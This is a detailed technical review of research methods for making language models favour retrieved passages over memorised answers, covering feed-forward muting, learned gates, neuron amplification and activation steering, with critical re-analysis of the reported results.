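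The formula for the activation ratio describes an older kind of feed-forward layer. Llama's layers are gated, as the implementation in EasyDeL, a software library for training language models, shows. They multiply each neuron's coefficient by a second number, so in the same notation, with λ added, the layer is:

FF(x) = λ · (SiLU(x · Gᵀ) ⊙ (x · Uᵀ)) · V

G and U are learned matrices, and ⊙ multiplies the two results neuron by neuron. SiLU(z) is z / (1 + e^(−z)), a smooth function similar to ReLU that can output small negative values.

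"Active" can therefore mean that the SiLU output is positive or that the product is positive, and the two definitions can give opposite results. The table shows two invented neurons.

| Neuron | Input to SiLU | SiLU output | Second number | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.76 | −1.0 | −1.76 |
| B | −1.0 | −0.27 | −3.0 | 0.81 |

Only A is active when judged by the SiLU output, but only B is active when judged by the product. The paper's formula leaves out the second number, so it doesn't settle which count was used to choose the layers.

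Neither count measures how much a neuron contributes. With ReLU, an inactive neuron has a coefficient of exactly zero. With SiLU, an input of −1 gives −0.27 and an input of 0.1 gives 0.05, so an "inactive" neuron can change the output more than an active one. The input's sign is therefore only a rough guide to whether a neuron in these layers is in use.

Muting doesn't have this ambiguity. V is linear, so multiplying every neuron's coefficient by λ is the same as multiplying the layer's output by λ.

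### What muting does before any training

Huang and colleagues tested whether the chosen layers affect the answer by scaling the layers' output and measuring the likelihood the model then assigned to the answers. Reducing the output shifted likelihood away from unfaithful answers. This is a stronger kind of evidence than the gap in activation, because the intervention changes only the layers, not the question or passage.

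The evidence would be even stronger with a clear result for faithful answers. If muting the layers makes those answers less likely too, it may simply be damaging the model. The appendix reports this comparison but describes the result in two incompatible ways, so it can't rule out such damage.

The poster's figures show how similar each version's answers are to the model's memorised answer and to the passage's answer, on a scale where 1 means identical.

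| Version | Similarity to memorised answer | Similarity to passage's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, without the passage | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Unmodified, with the passage | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Muted only | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Full ParamMute | 0.59 | 0.91 |

Muting alone made the answers less similar to the memorised ones, as intended, but it reduced their similarity to the passage's answer even more. Assuming the muted model had the passage in its prompt, its answers were barely closer to the passage's answer than those the unmodified model gave without the passage. A change in style, such as longer answers, could explain some of this drop. But if muting had only removed competing memories, the answers should have moved towards the passage's.

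Full ParamMute's answers are closer to the passage's answer than the unmodified model's are, and the muted model came that close only after training. Full ParamMute's similarity to the memorised answer is 0.59, only slightly below the unmodified model's 0.63 and well above that of the muted model without training.

### The two training losses

Huang and colleagues call the training stage knowledge-augmented adaptation. It uses the question q, the passage c and the correct answer y*, and combines two objectives. The first is ordinary fine-tuning with the passage in the prompt:

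L = −log P(y* | q, c)

The second is a preference objective, which compares the same answer with and without the passage. Training raises log P(y* | q, c) and lowers log P(y* | q), which widens the difference between them:

log P(y* | q, c) − log P(y* | q)

Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 with the passage and 0.1 without it (invented numbers, using natural logarithms). The fine-tuning loss is 0.51, and the difference between the two log probabilities is 1.79. If training raises the probability with the passage to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.22 and the difference grows to 2.08. If training halves the probability without the passage to 0.05, the loss stays at 0.51 but the difference grows to 2.48. The preference objective therefore rewards the model for getting worse at answering from memory as well as better at using the passage.

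The preference objective also targets a different memory from the one that causes the conflict. For example, a model may have memorised 1932 as the year a bridge opened, while the passage gives the correct year, 1936. The objective makes "1936" less likely when there is no passage, but it doesn't directly make "1932" less likely, with or without the passage. Instead, fine-tuning suppresses "1932" when the passage is present by raising the probability of "1936" at the expense of every other answer.

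The code supports fine-tuning alone or training with the preference objective, which is recommended when faithfulness matters most. OpenBMB released one model of each kind. *ParamMute-8B-KTO* is described as trained with KTO, an existing preference-training method, so its training may not exactly match the objective in the paper.

### Results on CoFaithfulQA

Huang and colleagues compared ParamMute with two methods that need no training and four that do. The first two are a prompt and COIECD, a form of contrastive decoding that adapts to signs of conflict. The other four are ordinary fine-tuning; KAFT, which also fine-tunes on altered and irrelevant passages; and C-DPO and DDR, which train on preferences between answers.

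The table gives averages over the benchmark's datasets. The memorisation ratios are calculated from these averages, so they may differ slightly from an average of the ratios for each dataset.

| Method | Context recall | Memory recall | Memorisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model with the passage | 63.4 | 10.9 | 14.7% |
| Prompt | 62.2 | 10.0 | 13.9% |
| COIECD | 62.8 | 10.3 | 14.1% |
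| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.8 | 6.8 | 9.1% |
| KAFT | 69.2 | 6.9 | 9.1% |
| C-DPO | 65.6 | 7.0 | 9.6% |
| DDR | 69.5 | 6.9 | 9.0% |
| ParamMute | 69.5 | 6.2 | 8.2% |

(The poster shows 69.6 for ParamMute and 67.7 for fine-tuning, but the scores in the paper average 69.54 and 67.79.)

The paper's headline result is that ParamMute improves context recall by 6.17 points over the unmodified model. Ordinary fine-tuning achieves 4.42 of those points without muting anything. DDR averages 69.47, which is 0.07 points below ParamMute, or seven answers in 10,000. That difference is far too small to establish that either method follows the passage better.

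ParamMute has a clearer but still modest lead in memory recall. It gives the memorised answer about 0.6 points less often than ordinary fine-tuning, the next best method on this measure. The unmodified model's memory recall was only 10.9%, even though its memory conflicts with the passage on every question in the benchmark. No method could therefore have gained much by removing memorised answers alone.

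The two methods that need no training barely changed the results and slightly lowered context recall. A prompt helped far more in Jin and colleagues' tests on capitals, but those tests used older models with more room for improvement.

The training and test data come from the same collection, so training can also teach a model what kind of answer the benchmark expects. This gives trained methods an advantage over prompting. The fairest test of muting is therefore to compare the muted model with one that had the same training but kept all its feed-forward layers on.

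### Muting makes little difference after training

The ablations include that model. The table shows average context recall and memory recall on CoFaithfulQA for ParamMute and four variants.

| Variant | Context recall | Memory recall |
|---|---|---|
| Full ParamMute | 69.54 | 6.18 |
| Training without muting | 69.47 | 7.01 |
| Muting without the adaptation stage | 68.57 | 6.32 |
| Muting random layers instead | 67.65 | 7.20 |
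| Muting attention blocks instead | 68.35 | 6.81 |

Training without muting accounts for 6.10 points of the 6.17-point gain in context recall, and muting adds the remaining 0.07. Muting has a larger effect on memory recall, which it lowers by another 0.83 points, from 7.01 to 6.18.

If these figures count answers and few answers match both sources, muting removed 83 memorised answers per 10,000 but added only seven faithful ones. The other 76 became answers that match neither the passage nor the recorded memory. The memorisation ratio improves from about 9.2% to 8.2%, although the model follows the passage hardly more often than before.

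The variant without the adaptation stage is harder to interpret because it is unclear whether it was trained. Its name suggests that its layers were muted without any training. If so, muting alone raised context recall from 63.37 to 68.57, which would be strong evidence for suppression. But that is hard to reconcile with the similarity scores on the poster, where muting alone made the answers less similar to the passage. According to the appendix, all models were also trained for 2,100 steps.

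Most plausibly, every row in the table includes some training, and the variant without adaptation has ordinary fine-tuning but not the preference objective. The code has a setting for this combination. If so, the results form two pairs, and the two results in each pair differ only in whether the eight layers are muted.

| Training | Context recall, layers on | Context recall, layers muted | Memory recall, layers on | Memory recall, layers muted |
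|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.79 | 68.57 | 6.8 | 6.32 |
| Both objectives | 69.47 | 69.54 | 7.01 | 6.18 |

Muting adds 0.78 points of context recall after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.07 after training with both objectives. It lowers memory recall by about half a point in the first case and 0.83 in the second. All four changes are in the intended direction, but they are small compared with the 4.42 points that fine-tuning adds to the unmodified model. The preference objective adds 1.68 points with the layers unmuted, more than muting adds in either case.

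If the variant really had no training, either muting or training alone could produce most of the improvement, and adding the other would help little. Muting would still add only 0.07 points to the final model's context recall.

### Why the choice of layers still matters

Muting eight random layers gave context recall 1.89 points lower and memory recall 1.02 points higher than muting the chosen eight. It was also worse on both measures than ordinary training with no muting, so switching off feed-forward layers does some harm in itself.

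That can be true even if the conflicting memories are not in the chosen layers. These layers may hold more of the memorised answers, or the model may need them less to extract a short answer from a passage. The drop in memory recall favours the first explanation, but the almost unchanged context recall fits the second just as well.

Huang and colleagues also chose the layers using the same benchmark they tested on. This gives the chosen layers an advantage over random ones, because any quirk of the benchmark that influenced the ranking is also present in the test. Choosing the layers on one set of questions and testing on another would remove that advantage.

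Muting attention blocks instead of feed-forward blocks lowered context recall by 1.19 points and reduced the benefit for memory recall. Some loss of context recall is expected, because the passage can influence the answer only through attention heads. The loss was small, however. After training, the model could evidently answer most of these questions without several attention blocks or several feed-forward blocks, so it is difficult to infer from the final scores what any one block did in the original model.

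As the number of muted layers, N, rises, memory recall falls steadily, but context recall drops sharply at around ten layers. Huang and colleagues suggest that muting more layers disrupts functions other than storing knowledge. The same disruption may occur on a smaller scale at eight layers, where training can still repair it. Within the eight layers, lower values of λ gave better results, so the main setting switches them off completely.

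### The errors that remain

Huang and colleagues also measured perplexity with and without the passage to test which source the model relies on. They take the results as further evidence that ParamMute makes the model rely less on memory and more on the passage. However, the preference objective trains the model to assign the correct answer a high probability with the passage and a low probability without it, so successful training would produce a perplexity gap even if no layer had been muted.

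In the ParamMute paper's analysis of 50 remaining errors, 11 (22%) were memorised answers, which gives a rough idea of how much more suppression could achieve. With such a small sample, the true share could be between about 13% and 35%, but the benchmark scores suggest a similar figure. ParamMute fails to give the passage's answer about 30.5% of the time and gives the memorised answer 6.2% of the time, so memorised answers account for roughly a fifth of its failures.

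Replacing every memorised answer with the passage's answer would raise context recall from 69.5% to about 76%. In the other failures, the model's answer matches neither the passage nor the memorised answer, so muting more layers can't be expected to fix them. Muting more than about ten layers also makes the model follow the passage less.

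## Learning how much each feed-forward layer should contribute

ParamMute switches off the same eight feed-forward layers for every question, whether or not the passage can be trusted. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, instead put a gate on every feed-forward layer and train the gates to set each layer's strength as the model answers. They first released the method in June 2026 under the name SHIFT. (This is not the Li who led the work on JuICE.)

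SPARK also has a broader aim than ParamMute. It is meant to make the model follow the passage when its memory is wrong, but keep its memorised answer when the passage is wrong.

### A gate that can turn a layer up or down

Each gate computes a suppression coefficient from x, the current token's vector at that layer:

λ(x) = r · σ(w · x + b)

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights w and the bias b separately for each layer, while r is a fixed number that determines the range. The model multiplies the feed-forward layer's output by λ(x) before adding it to the residual stream.

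Li and colleagues set r to 2, so λ can take any value between 0 and 2, and a gate can strengthen its layer as well as weaken it. It can't switch a layer off completely, as ParamMute does, or reverse its output, as Yu and colleagues did with a memory head.

Before training, every weight in w is 0 and b is logit(1/r), which is 0 when r = 2. The logit is the inverse of the sigmoid, so σ(b) = 1/r and λ = r · (1/r) = 1 for every input. A model with untrained gates therefore gives the same answers as the original, and training can then raise or lower each layer's strength.

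The table applies such a gate to the feed-forward layer in the invented France example, where "Rome" always scores 3.0, for three different inputs.

| w · x + b | λ | Score of "Paris" | P(Paris) | P(Rome) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.24 | 2.36 | 34% | 66% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.50 | 62% | 38% |
| 2 | 1.76 | 4.64 | 84% | 16% |

The same gate can favour "Rome" on one prompt and "Paris" on another, which no fixed coefficient can do.

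In Llama 3.1 8B, each gate has 4,096 weights and one bias, so all 32 gates together have about 131,000 parameters, or 0.0016% of the model. Each gate scales its layer's whole output by one number, so it cannot adjust parts of that output separately.

### Training the gates on two kinds of conflict

To build the training set, Li and colleagues asked the model each question five times without a passage. If at least three answers agreed, they took that answer as the model's memory, and they dropped the question otherwise. They then made two kinds of example:

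- If the memorised answer was wrong, they supplied the passage containing the correct answer, and the model had to give that answer.
- If the memorised answer was right, they supplied a retrieved passage on a similar topic that didn't contain it, and the model had to give its memorised answer anyway.

The second kind makes up 47% of the training examples for Qwen3 1.7B and 49% for Qwen3 8B. The prompt also warns that the background information may be incorrect and tells the model to judge whether to believe the passage or itself.

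Training uses GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt:

1. The model writes four answers to a question with its passage.
2. Each answer earns up to 1 point for format, meaning that it appears inside the required tags, and 1 point if it exactly matches the reference answer after minor differences such as capital letters and punctuation are removed.
3. The algorithm compares each answer's reward with those of the other three.
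4. It adjusts the gates to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. The rest of the model stays frozen.

One of the paper's test questions asks who was originally cast as Indiana Jones. The passage names Tom Selleck, but the model's memorised answer is Harrison Ford. If the model gave four answers, "Tom Selleck", "Selleck", "Harrison Ford" and an empty pair of tags, they would earn 2, 1, 1 and 0.5 points. Training would favour the first, but "Selleck" would earn no more than "Harrison Ford", so training would affect how the model phrases its answers as well as which source it uses.

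The second point rewards the model for being correct, although Li and colleagues call it a faithfulness reward. In nearly half the examples, the model gets this point for giving an answer that the passage doesn't support.

Two penalties limit how far training can change the model. One keeps the model's word probabilities close to those of the original model. The other pulls w and b towards zero, which moves every layer back towards its normal strength when r = 2.

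### Large gains in a small model and small gains in a larger one

MRQA is a collection of question-answering datasets that come with passages. The table shows F1 (word overlap) on six of them.

| Dataset | 1.7B, unmodified | 1.7B, fine-tuned | 1.7B, SPARK | 8B, unmodified | 8B, fine-tuned | 8B, SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.4 | 64.8 | 69.3 | 78.8 | 73.1 | 79.1 |
| SearchQA | 53.9 | 61.8 | 63.9 | 75.1 | 76.4 | 76.3 |
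| NewsQA | 33.1 | 50.5 | 52.9 | 60.2 | 59.1 | 60.9 |
| Natural Questions | 55.1 | 61.0 | 65.6 | 71.0 | 69.4 | 71.6 |
| TriviaQA | 62.5 | 68.9 | 74.2 | 81.1 | 78.2 | 82.3 |
| SQuAD | 68.2 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 84.3 | 85.9 | 85.5 |
| Average | 56.0 | 63.4 | 67.0 | 75.1 | 73.7 | 75.9 |

(The paper prints an average of 75.23 for the fine-tuned 8B model, but its six scores average 73.69.)

SPARK adds 10.9 points in the 1.7B model but only 0.9 in the 8B model. Ordinary fine-tuning alone adds 7.3 points in the small model. In the large model, fine-tuning lowers the average, so SPARK's advantage over it comes partly from avoiding that drop. SPARK also kept scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, close to those of the original models.

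The same pattern appears in other models. Average F1 across Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD rose from 22.5 to 54.3 in Llama 3.2 1B but only from 74.8 to 77.7 in Llama 3.1 8B.

These scores don't measure whether SPARK suppresses memorised answers. The tests include questions where the model's memory and the passage agree, and the paper doesn't report context recall or memory recall. Some of the gains also seem to come from neater answers. For Llama 3.2 3B, exact matches on those three datasets rose by 6.7 points, but accuracy, a more lenient measure, rose by only 0.6.

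### Much of the small model's gain may be learning to answer in the right format

Li and colleagues trained three more versions of SPARK, each without one part of the training objective, and tested them on three of the datasets. The table gives average F1 on these datasets, including the unmodified model's for comparison.

| Version | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 57.2 | 75.7 |
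| Without the reward for correct answers | 64.1 | 75.7 |
| Without the format reward | 66.0 | 75.6 |
| Without the penalty on gate weights | 66.8 | 75.5 |
| Full SPARK | 67.9 | 76.7 |

In the small 1.7B model, gates rewarded only for putting an answer in the required tags, whether or not it is correct, still achieve 7.0 of the 10.7 points that SPARK gains. On Natural Questions, they score higher than full SPARK, 66.4 to 65.6. The unmodified model sometimes left its answer empty, as two of the paper's examples show, so learning to supply one could raise its score considerably without changing how it weighs memory against the passage.

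Removing the format reward reduces performance less, but this doesn't show that format is unimportant. An answer outside the tags can't earn the correctness reward either, so that reward also trains the model to use the format.

In the 8B model, full SPARK scores just 1.0 point higher than the unmodified model on these datasets, and dropping any one part leaves the score at or slightly below the unmodified model's. It is odd that three quite different omissions each remove the whole gain. Repeated training runs would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

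### What happens when the passage is wrong

A method that always weakens memory should do badly when memory is right and the passage is wrong. Li and colleagues tested this with Qwen3 8B in the paper's appendix, using the same kinds of passage as in training. They also tested Knowledgeable-R1, a reinforcement-learning method designed to help models resist misleading passages (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2026, *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement*). The table averages F1 over the six datasets.

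| Situation | Unmodified | Knowledgeable-R1 | SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and passage both right | 84.8 | 85.2 | 85.5 |
| Memory right, passage wrong | 40.5 | 41.3 | 52.0 |
| Memory wrong, passage right | 66.1 | 66.0 | 66.1 |

In this model, SPARK gains 11.5 points when the passage is wrong and memory is right, with improvements of 8 to 14 points on every dataset. But it gains nothing when the passage is right and memory is wrong, which is the case ParamMute and the earlier methods were designed to fix. On four of the six datasets, its score in that case is slightly lower than the unmodified model's.

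The "wrong" passages that Li and colleagues chose didn't contain the memorised answer, but they didn't have to state a different one. In one example, the question asks which Old Trafford club Joe Ford played for, and the passage describes a different footballer, Peter Ford. The unmodified 1.7B model answers "Unknown", while SPARK gives the memorised answer, "Manchester United".

"Unknown" is a reasonable reply if the model should rely on the passage. Another example asks who was elected president of Mexico in 2000, and its supposedly wrong passage mentions "Fox" and the transfer of power that year. SPARK's answer, "Vicente Fox", agrees with both the passage and the model's memory.

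The test therefore measures, at least in part, whether a model will answer from memory when the passage is irrelevant or incomplete. This is useful because retrievers often return such passages, but it is different from resisting a fluent passage that supports a false answer. SPARK's results here don't show how it would handle the fake news article about Joe Biden that ParamMute followed.

### How far the gates depend on their input

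If w stayed at zero during training, each gate could learn only its bias. Each layer would then have the same strength for every prompt, as in ParamMute, although that strength could be any value between 0 and 2. The benefit of making the gates depend on the input is the improvement over this fixed version.

A fixed strength should involve a trade-off. Turning memory up would help when the passage is wrong and hurt when memory is wrong, and turning it down would do the reverse. SPARK improves results when the passage is wrong without hurting them when memory is wrong, as one would expect if its gates adapt to the prompt. But a fixed change could do much the same here, because so many of the wrong passages are irrelevant. Making the model more likely to answer from memory when the passage offers no answer might do little harm when the passage contains one.

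The gate values give more direct evidence. Li and colleagues recorded the values of all the gates in Qwen3 8B for 1,200 prompts. The model's memory was right and the passage wrong in 444 of them, and the reverse was true in the other 756. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict which group a prompt belonged to from the gate values alone. Its AUC was 0.707 after SPARK's training. It was necessarily 0.5 before training, because every gate then had the value 1.

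The trained gates therefore vary with the input, and their values are moderately related to which source is right. Part of this relation may come from differences between the datasets. Among the questions available for these tests, Qwen3 8B's memorised answer was right for 20% in NewsQA but 81% in SearchQA. If the 1,200 prompts had a similar imbalance, gates that responded only to the style of a news article would still help the classifier. ReDeEP's combined score had the same weakness.

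### The gates act mostly on late layers

Li and colleagues also looked for neurons that behave differently in the two kinds of conflict. They compared each neuron's average activation at the last prompt token when only memory was right with its average when only the passage was right. They called a neuron scenario-sensitive if the difference passed a strict significance test. The table gives the average share of such neurons in models with SPARK's gates.

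| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.8% | 25.4% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.1% | 5.2% | 57.6% |

The unmodified models already have this pattern. SPARK lowers the overall share only slightly, from 31.2% to 29.6% in the small model and from 21.4% to 20.9% in the large one, so the gates seem to use a difference that existed before training.

The gates differ most from 1 in layers with many sensitive neurons. Across layers, the correlation between the size of a gate's change and the share of sensitive neurons is 0.68 in the 1.7B model and 0.77 in the 8B model. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that training identified the layers most relevant to knowledge conflicts.

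The correlation is strong, but depth could explain it. Late layers may have more sensitive neurons because they process more of the text's meaning, and they may have larger gate changes because they are closer to the output. Comparing layers of similar depth would help to test this. The correlation also uses each gate's distance from 1 in either direction, so it doesn't show whether SPARK mainly weakens or strengthens the late layers.

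These neurons may not detect conflict either. Both groups of prompts involve a conflict, but in one group the model has memorised the answer and the passage lacks it, while in the other the passage contains the answer and the model hasn't memorised it. A neuron that responds to familiar subjects, or to a passage that fits the question, would pass the same test. With more than 18,000 prompts per model, even small differences can be statistically significant. ParamMute's ranking of layers has a similar problem.

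### Two methods that need no training

Two other methods also work inside the feed-forward layers but don't train the model. The older one strengthens the passage's influence. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *IRCAN*, look for "context-aware neurons" in the feed-forward layers and multiply their weights by a factor of 2 to 20. To score a neuron, they record its activation v_q with the question alone and v_cq with the context added. They then run the model with the context and move the neuron from the first value to the second in 20 small steps, averaging the gradient of the correct answer's probability over the steps:

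score = (v_cq − v_q) × average gradient

A neuron scores highly if the context changes its activation a lot and that change makes the correct answer more likely. Scoring requires examples with known answers. IRCAN strengthens at most 16 neurons, chosen from those that rank highly on the most examples.

On MemoTrap's proverb-ending task, this raised accuracy from 24.5% to 56.1% in LLaMA-2-7B and from 20.3% to 47.8% in LLaMA-3-8B. Strengthening the same number of random neurons had almost no effect.

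The gains were much smaller on multiple-choice questions with misleading explanations, especially in the more capable models. IRCAN also lowered LLaMA-3-8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 50.7 to 36.9, though Shi and colleagues conclude that it rarely harms general abilities. They didn't test it on retrieved passages.

Li and colleagues tested IRCAN alongside SPARK on the six MRQA datasets. IRCAN did worse than the unmodified model in 11 of the 12 tests, and the average score fell from 56.0 to 45.1 in the small model and from 75.1 to 74.1 in the large one. These results come from the developers of a competing method, and IRCAN needs tuning, which Shi and colleagues did by searching for the best number of neurons and the best factor on each dataset separately. Still, the losses suggest that adjusting neurons that help a model complete altered proverbs doesn't generally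 make it follow passages.

The newer method is based on the observation that a model can favour the passage's answer at one layer but not produce it in the final output. In *CoRect*, Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026) used the vocabulary matrix to turn each layer's residual stream into word scores in 500 cases where the passage conflicted with the model's memorised answer. In 282 of them, the correct answer was the top word at some layer but not in the final output. In 128 of those, it stayed on top until the last layer.

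They attribute this to feed-forward layers overwriting what attention copied from the passage, but accept that some changes in rank may be legitimate reasoning. Critics of ReDeEP's parametric score have also pointed out that reading early layers this way is unreliable.

CoRect doesn't need to know the correct answer. For each new token, it runs the model once with the full prompt and once with only the instructions, then looks for words that the full prompt makes more likely in the last few layers. Among the best candidates, it favours one that appears in the context and receives a lot of attention there. This word becomes the target, with t for its vector in the vocabulary matrix. A feed-forward layer with output u opposes the target if u · t is negative, and CoRect then changes the layer's output to:

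u′ = u − α · ((u · t) / ‖t‖²) · t

At α = 1, this removes the part of the output that lowers the target's score and leaves the rest unchanged. When α is above 1, the layer raises the target's score instead. For example, if a layer lowers the score of "Rome" by 1.2, its contribution becomes 0 at α = 1 and +0.6 at α = 1.5. CoRect can therefore be more selective than ParamMute or SPARK, which scale a layer's whole output. But it depends on choosing the right target, and it doesn't check whether the passage is true.

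Ma and colleagues report that CoRect consistently improves faithfulness in question answering and summarisation.

### No direct comparison with ParamMute

The SPARK paper does not include ParamMute in its main tables or appendix, although OpenBMB released the code for both methods. ParamMute would have been the most informative comparison because it changes the same kind of component by a fixed amount.

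The published scores aren't directly comparable, because the two papers used different models, questions and measures. SPARK's nearest equivalent to ParamMute's benchmark is the set of questions on which Qwen3 8B's memory was wrong and the passage was right, and SPARK gained nothing on those questions. Muting also added almost nothing to context recall in the fully trained ParamMute model, so neither paper provides good evidence that turning down feed-forward layers makes an 8-billion-parameter model follow correct passages more often.

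## Steering the model's activations instead of switching parts off

Most of the methods so far change how strongly particular heads or feed-forward layers write to the residual stream. Steering instead edits the stream directly. It assumes that the choice between passage and memory corresponds to a direction in the stream, so that moving the vector along that direction shifts the model towards one or the other. If that is right, researchers don't have to find the heads or layers that recall a memorised answer such as "Paris".

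### One number that selects the source

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on prompts that contain a false fact followed by an instruction either to ignore the context or to answer only from it. They first looked for the layers where the instruction takes effect by copying attention outputs from a prompt with one instruction into a prompt with the other. Doing this at layers 12 to 16 switched the answer. The passage's answer became readable only after layer 24, so the model seems to choose a source first and fetch the answer later.

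They then searched layer 16 for a single direction that carries the instruction. Any vector h in the stream has a component along a unit vector u, with size u · h. In training, they swapped this size between matched prompts with opposite instructions, and adjusted u to make the answer switch as reliably as possible. To steer a prompt that has no instruction, they set the size to a constant c:

h′ = h − (u · h) u + c u

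They used c = 6 to steer towards the passage and c = −6 to steer towards memory. With c = 6, a prompt with u · h = −2 moves 8 units towards the passage, while one at 5 moves 1 unit.

Pair accuracy counts an example only if the model gives the passage's answer at one setting and the memorised answer at the other. Steering reached 83%, compared with 95% for written instructions. The same u reached 73% in the Instruct model before fine-tuning, well above written instructions, but 0% in the base model without worked examples. Steering also worked on two-step questions and arithmetic, though the model followed the context best when it could copy the answer directly.

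One direction can therefore control the source of an answer, but the model may not use that direction without intervention. Training selected u from a 4,096-dimensional space for its power to change answers, so u could act through a mechanism that the model rarely uses. However, across versions of the model, the gap in u · h between the two instructions correlated strongly (0.908) with how well each version followed them, which is some evidence that the model does normally use this direction.

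### Steering with sparse features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a residual-stream vector as a sum of a few vectors from a very large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a feature, ideally has a single meaning. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2024) uses these features in a method called SpARE. The method divides conflict prompts by which answer the model gave, a comparison that ParamMute's layer ranking doesn't make. It then picks the features whose activity best predicted that answer. SpARE subtracts the features linked to the unwanted source and adds those linked to the wanted one.

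On NQ-Swap, SpARE raised the share of Llama 3 8B's answers that matched the passage from 42.7% to 77.7%. Steering in the other direction raised the share of memorised answers from 26.6% to 47.5%. Adding three examples to the prompt, each with an answer that followed its passage, achieved 73.4% without any change to the network. On MacNoise, a second dataset of altered passages, SpARE reached 92.2%, while the examples lowered the score from 69.4% to 51.8%.

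With subtraction alone, the half of the method closest to suppression, the model never gave either the memorised answer or the one in the retrieved text. Zhao and colleagues conclude that subtraction removes the features behind the original behaviour. But it evidently didn't make the model give the competing answer instead, and a model that never gives either answer may simply be damaged. Adding features without subtracting any did worse than leaving the model unchanged.

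Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, reached a different conclusion about adding. They found that some single features steered better than SpARE's whole set, and that many others were redundant. Their method, KPI, chooses a much smaller set:

1. In each layer, take the ten features that best predict faithful answers.
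2. Strengthen each one separately and record which features it activates most in the same and later layers.
3. Rank features by how many others activate them.
4. Find the layer with the most effective high-ranking feature, and keep the high-ranking features in that layer and earlier ones.

This leaves 8 to 15 features, which KPI only ever adds. On questions where the model had ignored the passage, KPI made it follow the passage 51% to 79% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. The headline 18% improvement over SpARE is relative and amounts to about 10 percentage points. More than half of that gain comes from one of the six comparisons, Gemma 2 9B on MacNoise, where SpARE was steering poorly chosen layers.

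KPI's advantage is clearer on FaithEval, whose passages argue for unusual answers. Zhang and colleagues reused the features and settings from the simpler datasets. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the passage.

| Method and source of its features | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 51.7 | 48.0 | 52.0 |
| SpARE, NQ-Swap | 22.4 | 13.1 | 50.6 |
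| SpARE, MacNoise | 20.0 | 11.1 | 60.4 |
| KPI, NQ-Swap | 58.1 | 60.9 | 60.5 |
| KPI, MacNoise | 61.2 | 60.2 | 61.4 |

KPI improved scores by 6 to 13 points in every case, while SpARE made both Llama models much worse. KPI still has side effects, such as lowering Llama 3 8B's score on the GSM8K mathematics problems from 38.2 to between 33.0 and 35.7.

In Gemma, strengthening KPI's main feature made most heads in a later layer attend more to the answer in the passage. Steering can therefore work through attention heads, which PH3 and JuICE adjust directly.

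### Adding a vector and exchanging values

Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, tested whether a model uses such a direction when nobody steers it. They kept a false claim fixed and changed only how authoritative it sounded. In one prompt, the grass was "definitely purple", and in the other, this was an unverified rumour. Each model chose from 12 colours and followed the claim much more often when it sounded authoritative.

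To find the authority direction, they used pairs in which the claim is true, so that passage and memory support the same answer. At each layer, they subtracted the average vector for low-authority prompts from the average for high-authority ones:

d = μ_H − μ_L,  s = d / ‖d‖

These prompts contain no conflict, so the difference can't come from the model choosing between two sources. The direction also wasn't optimised to change answers, unlike that of Minder and colleagues.

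In Qwen2.5 7B, adding four times the vector d to low-authority conflict prompts raised the share of answers following the claim from 14% to 76%. Subtracting three times d from high-authority conflict prompts lowered that share from 90% to 6%. Both interventions were several times larger than the natural difference, so they show only that the direction can affect the answer.

Shih and colleagues therefore also exchanged the values that occur naturally in matched conflict prompts. With z = s · h for a prompt's value along the direction, a low-authority prompt receives its partner's value as follows:

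h′_L = h_L + (z_H − z_L) s

If the values along s are 5 and 2, the exchange raises the lower value by 3, whereas adding four times an average difference of 3 would raise it by 12. The high-authority prompt receives the low value in the same way. The exchange was repeated at eight layers, and the model recomputed everything in between.

The result is the gap closure. With p for the share of answers that follow the claim, and an arrow for a prompt that has received its partner's value:

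gap closure = [(p_L←H − p_L) + (p_H − p_H←L)] / (p_H − p_L)

In an invented example, the model follows 90% of high-authority claims and 15% of low-authority ones, a gap of 75 points. The exchange changes these rates to 64% and 40%, which narrows the gap by 51 points to 24. The closure is therefore 51/75, or 68%.

Exchanging the values closed 68% of the gap in Qwen2.5 7B, 56% in Llama 3.1 8B and 30% in OLMo 2 7B, while random directions closed almost none of it. At 100%, the two kinds of prompt would get the same result. But if the direction carried the entire effect of authority, the exchange would reverse the gap and give 200%. As shares of a complete reversal, the results are therefore only 34%, 28% and 15%.

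The evidence that the effect is specific to authority is also uneven. In Qwen, the learned direction had about seven times the effect of the strongest matched controls. In Llama, it had only 1.2 times the effect of the best random direction that followed the usual spread of the model's activations, and in OLMo the difference was marginal.

Exchanging values along more directions brought Qwen closer to a full reversal on new colour facts, from 33% with one direction to 84% with four. However, directions built from shuffled authority labels often did just as well, so a set of directions can strongly affect which source the model follows without representing authority in particular.

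### What carries over from colours to materials

Shih and colleagues then wrote a second set of prompts, about what objects are made of, that shared no answers with the colour task. This let them vary the source of the direction and the source of the exchanged values independently. All these tests used Qwen2.5 7B.

| Direction learned on | Values taken from | Tested on | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
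| Materials | Materials | Materials | 57.4% |
| Colours | Materials | Materials | 8.5% |
| Materials | Colours | Materials | 68.4% |
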